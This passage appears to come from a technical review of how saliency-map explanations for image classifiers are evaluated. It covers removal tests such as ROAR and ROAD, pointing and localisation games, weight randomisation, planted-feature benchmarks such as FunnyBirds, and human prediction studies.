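The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information the visible pixels add once the mask is known. The test should measure this term. The second term is the information in the mask's shape, and the last is the information the mask would add beyond the edited image. If the holes are a uniform grey, the edited image reveals the mask, so the last term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's information.

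The remedy is to fill the holes so that they are hard to find. Rong and colleagues set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If some neighbours are missing too, they solve for all the missing values together. They then add a little noise so that a network can't detect the exact averages. The fill depends only on the visible pixels, so unlike blur it keeps none of the hidden content.

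They compared eight gradient-based methods by removing either the most important or the least important pixels first. The table gives the correlation between the resulting rankings of methods, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Grey fill | Interpolated fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
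| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Leakage through the mask can explain why the two removal orders disagree when removed pixels are filled with grey. If the mask's shape reveals the class, accuracy stays high, which counts against a map when the most important pixels are removed first and in its favour when the least important are removed first. With the grey fill, one smoothed version of integrated gradients was worst in one order and best in the other. With the interpolated fill, it was the best of the four integrated-gradient variants in both orders.

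With this fill, retraining changed the rankings so little that Rong and colleagues dropped it. They call the result ROAD, for remove and debias, and it took 33 seconds per method, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. More importantly, ROAD runs the original classifier, so a different network can't compensate by finding other evidence. But agreement between two orders of removal doesn't show that either ranking is right. Rong and colleagues note that perfect agreement may not even be desirable, since a method might be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

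#### Smooth maps get better scores

Both tests favour maps that mark compact areas. On a dataset of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area, both chosen without using the classifier, and then retrained.

| Share removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
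| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours but not a whole missing bird, so a randomly placed rectangle looks like a much better explanation than randomly chosen pixels, though both are equally uninformative.

In a version of the paper for a 2026 workshop, Song and colleagues also smoothed existing maps with a narrow Gaussian. This improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. As they point out, smoothing can't add information about the classifier, but it can make a map more accurate by averaging out noise, so the improvement may be partly genuine. The counts also don't measure how large the differences were, and some were small. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of bias because they had no signal to recover.

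Learned blur masks and extremal perturbations are smooth by design, so they should do well on these tests regardless of which region they mark. For example, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR test on CIFAR-10 in which extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM did slightly better than its own method, InputIBA. Smoothing InputIBA's maps nearly closed the gap. A tester could check whether a smooth mask's location matters by moving the same shape to random positions in the image and comparing the scores.

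### Whether the region lies on the object

Location tests are popular because they need only a set of labelled objects. Fong and Vedaldi ran the pointing game, which checks a map's strongest point, and a localisation test, which checks a box drawn around the marked area. "Difficult" images have a small target and objects of at least two classes. The last column gives each method's best result from three ways of drawing the box.

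| Method (2017) | Pointing, all images | Pointing, difficult images | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 27.9% | 17.9% | not tested |
| Gradient | 36.4% | 28.2% | 41.7% |
| Learned blur mask | 37.5% | 30.6% | 43.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 41.1% | 30.6% | 47.5% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 41.8% | 32.7% | 38.7% |
| Blurred circles of random size | 42.3% | 33.9% | not tested |
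| Grey sliding patch | 44.5% | 36.5% | 48.6% |
| Blurred circles of fixed size | 45.4% | 37.5% | not tested |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 51.0% | 42.0% | 57.0% |

Both tests concern location, but they rank the methods differently. The contrastive method was the best at pointing and the worst at drawing boxes. The sliding patch beat the learned mask at pointing but did worse on boxes, where it also fell behind a fixed central box, which had an error of 46.3%. A map with one sharp peak on a dog's nose will score a hit in the pointing game but give a box that is far too small.

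The learned mask was also at a disadvantage in pointing because its values stop at 0 and 1, so many pixels tie for the strongest point. Fong and Vedaldi explain in their supplement that they averaged the positions of tied points. If a mask fully marks two dogs, the average can fall on the grass between them. The supplement gives scores of 36.40% and 28.21% for the mask under its standard settings. The main paper reports the same figures for the gradient, so one pair is probably a copying error.

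The later method did much better. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* reports pointing scores for two classifiers on two photo collections, PASCAL VOC and COCO.

| Method (2019) | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6% | 69.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Gradient | 76.3% | 72.3% | 37.7% | 35.0% |
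| RISE | 86.9% | 86.4% | 50.8% | 54.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 90.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 79.9% | 90.7% | 49.7% | 58.5% |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0% | 88.9% | 51.5% | 56.5% |

Extremal perturbations came first in one column and were close to the best in the others. We can't credit the whole improvement since 2017 to the fixed area, because the classifiers were different and Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi also processed the masks. For each image, they added up masks of four sizes and smoothed the sum, which gives a single peak and avoids ties. They also chose smaller masks for COCO because its objects are smaller, a choice based on the objects rather than the classifier.

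A correct map can point away from the object, as with the car on the road. Suppose a classifier recognises 70 of 100 boats by the boat and 30 by the water around it. A correct map then gets a pointing score of 70%, while a boat detector that ignores the classifier gets 100%. A low pointing score is therefore a reason to look at the misses. Blurring the place where the map points and then the object shows whether a miss comes from the map or the classifier, as in Fong and Vedaldi's test with the spoon and the jar.

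### Randomising the classifier's weights

An explanation of a classifier has to change when the classifier changes. Adebayo and colleagues test this by replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first. If the map for a photograph of a bird still outlines the bird afterwards, it reflects the contents of the photograph rather than what the classifier learned.

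*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* applies this check to VGG16, and the masks change markedly as more layers are randomized. The paper shows this with example images and does not measure how similar the masks are. The check also uses a version of the method that combines preservation and deletion, while most of the paper's other results use preservation alone.

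A removal method should usually pass a test of whether its map changes when the classifier's weights change. A failure would point to a fault in the search, such as penalties so strong that every mask ends up as a central blob. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map of random noise generated anew each time would also pass.

### Planting the evidence

None of the checks so far compares the map with a known correct answer. A researcher could create one by controlling the data. For example, they could shuffle the labels of a set of photographs so that the content predicts nothing, then stamp a small mark on every image of one class. A classifier with high accuracy on new images must be using the mark, and a map for that class should highlight it.

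*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) modifies datasets to obtain a known answer of this kind. The paper reports several deficiencies in saliency maps and two other types of explanation, and recommends that new methods pass such a test before deployment. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) instead trains models for which the relative importance of features is known, and compares maps between pairs of models and pairs of inputs. Some methods were more likely than others to mark features that mattered little.

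A planted stamp shows which region a map should highlight only in images that contain the stamp. With two classes, the classifier can recognise the unstamped class by the missing stamp, as it did with the colourful patches beside skin lesions. An unstamped image then has no correct region to highlight, so the test should use only stamped images.

#### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoid patches by rendering their images with a computer. Their 50 artificial species differ in beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To remove a beak, they render the same scene again without it, which leaves no grey square or hole. They also train the classifiers on birds with missing parts, so the test images resemble the training images. When the remaining parts fit several species, the training target gives those species equal probability.

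They tested 24 combinations of classifiers and explanation methods. Several of their scores are cleaner versions of the removal tests above:

- The single-deletion score compares the importance that a map gives each part with the drop in the logit when that part disappears.
- The preservation and deletion checks keep or remove all the parts that a map marks and record whether the predicted species changes.
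- Another score uses the sets of parts that are enough to identify a species. If beak and wings are enough, and so are tail and feet, a map that marks only the beak and the tail covers half of either set and scores 0.5.

A map that marks every part would get a perfect result on the previous score, so a separate score penalises marking irrelevant parts. Another check is how often removing a background object lowers the logit by less than 5%, because any map would look right if the classifier responded to the whole scene.

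The single-deletion score removes one part at a time, so it has the same weakness as a sliding patch. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes a simplified model in which each part acts separately. Redundancy is common in this dataset, where only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts are species. If the species are a random sample, about 86% can still be identified without the tail and about 96% without the eyes. A classifier could therefore use the tail heavily and still recognise most birds without it.

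For removal methods, the benchmark separates the effect of removing a part from the effect of what replaces it, which are usually mixed together. Its answer key comes from familiar images, but LIME, RISE and sliding patches still make their maps with grey or black areas that the classifier has never seen. If such a map disagrees with the measured effect of removing a part, the method's own replacement is a likely cause. Rerunning the method with rendered removals would test this. The answer key favours removal methods over gradient maps because it is also made by removing parts. That seems fair if the question is what happens when a part disappears, but it doesn't settle which parts the network uses when all five are present.

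### People as meta-predictors

As of 2026, there is no agreed ranking of removal methods. LIME had a better deletion score than the learned mask, extremal perturbations match the best gradient-based methods at pointing, and smooth masks have an unfair advantage under ROAR and ROAD. Papers still evaluate new methods on the older curves; *What Pixels Are Enough?*, for example, reports its gain over iGOS++ as an insertion score.

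Treating explanations as meta-predictors suggests judging them differently, by whether a person who has seen them can predict what the classifier will do. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested how useful heatmaps are in three realistic situations, with 1,150 participants. Each method's benefit varied widely between situations. They conclude that improving the scores of existing heatmaps is not enough, and that people also need other kinds of information about a classifier.

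That fits the earlier experiment, in which students with heatmaps predicted the classifier's scores barely better than chance, while those with structured attention graphs did much better. A heatmap ranks regions, but it doesn't show whether the classifier needs two regions together or can use either one, and the students needed to know this to answer correctly.

A study that tests heatmaps by asking participants to predict a classifier's labels should include about as many photographs that the classifier gets wrong as ones it gets right. If the classifier is right on 95% of the photographs instead, a participant who ignores the heatmap and names the object will predict its label 95% of the time. The study also needs a control group that sees no heatmaps, because people learn to predict a classifier from its answers alone. If that group predicts 60% of the outputs and the group with heatmaps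 63%, the heatmaps contributed only 3 percentage points.

The most direct version for a blurred-region test would show participants a photograph with its learned mask, then a new blurred region, and ask whether the classifier's score will fall by at least half. Some new regions should overlap the mask and others should avoid it. The experimenter can run the classifier on each edited picture and count the wrong predictions, which gives the loss of the rule people actually took from the mask.
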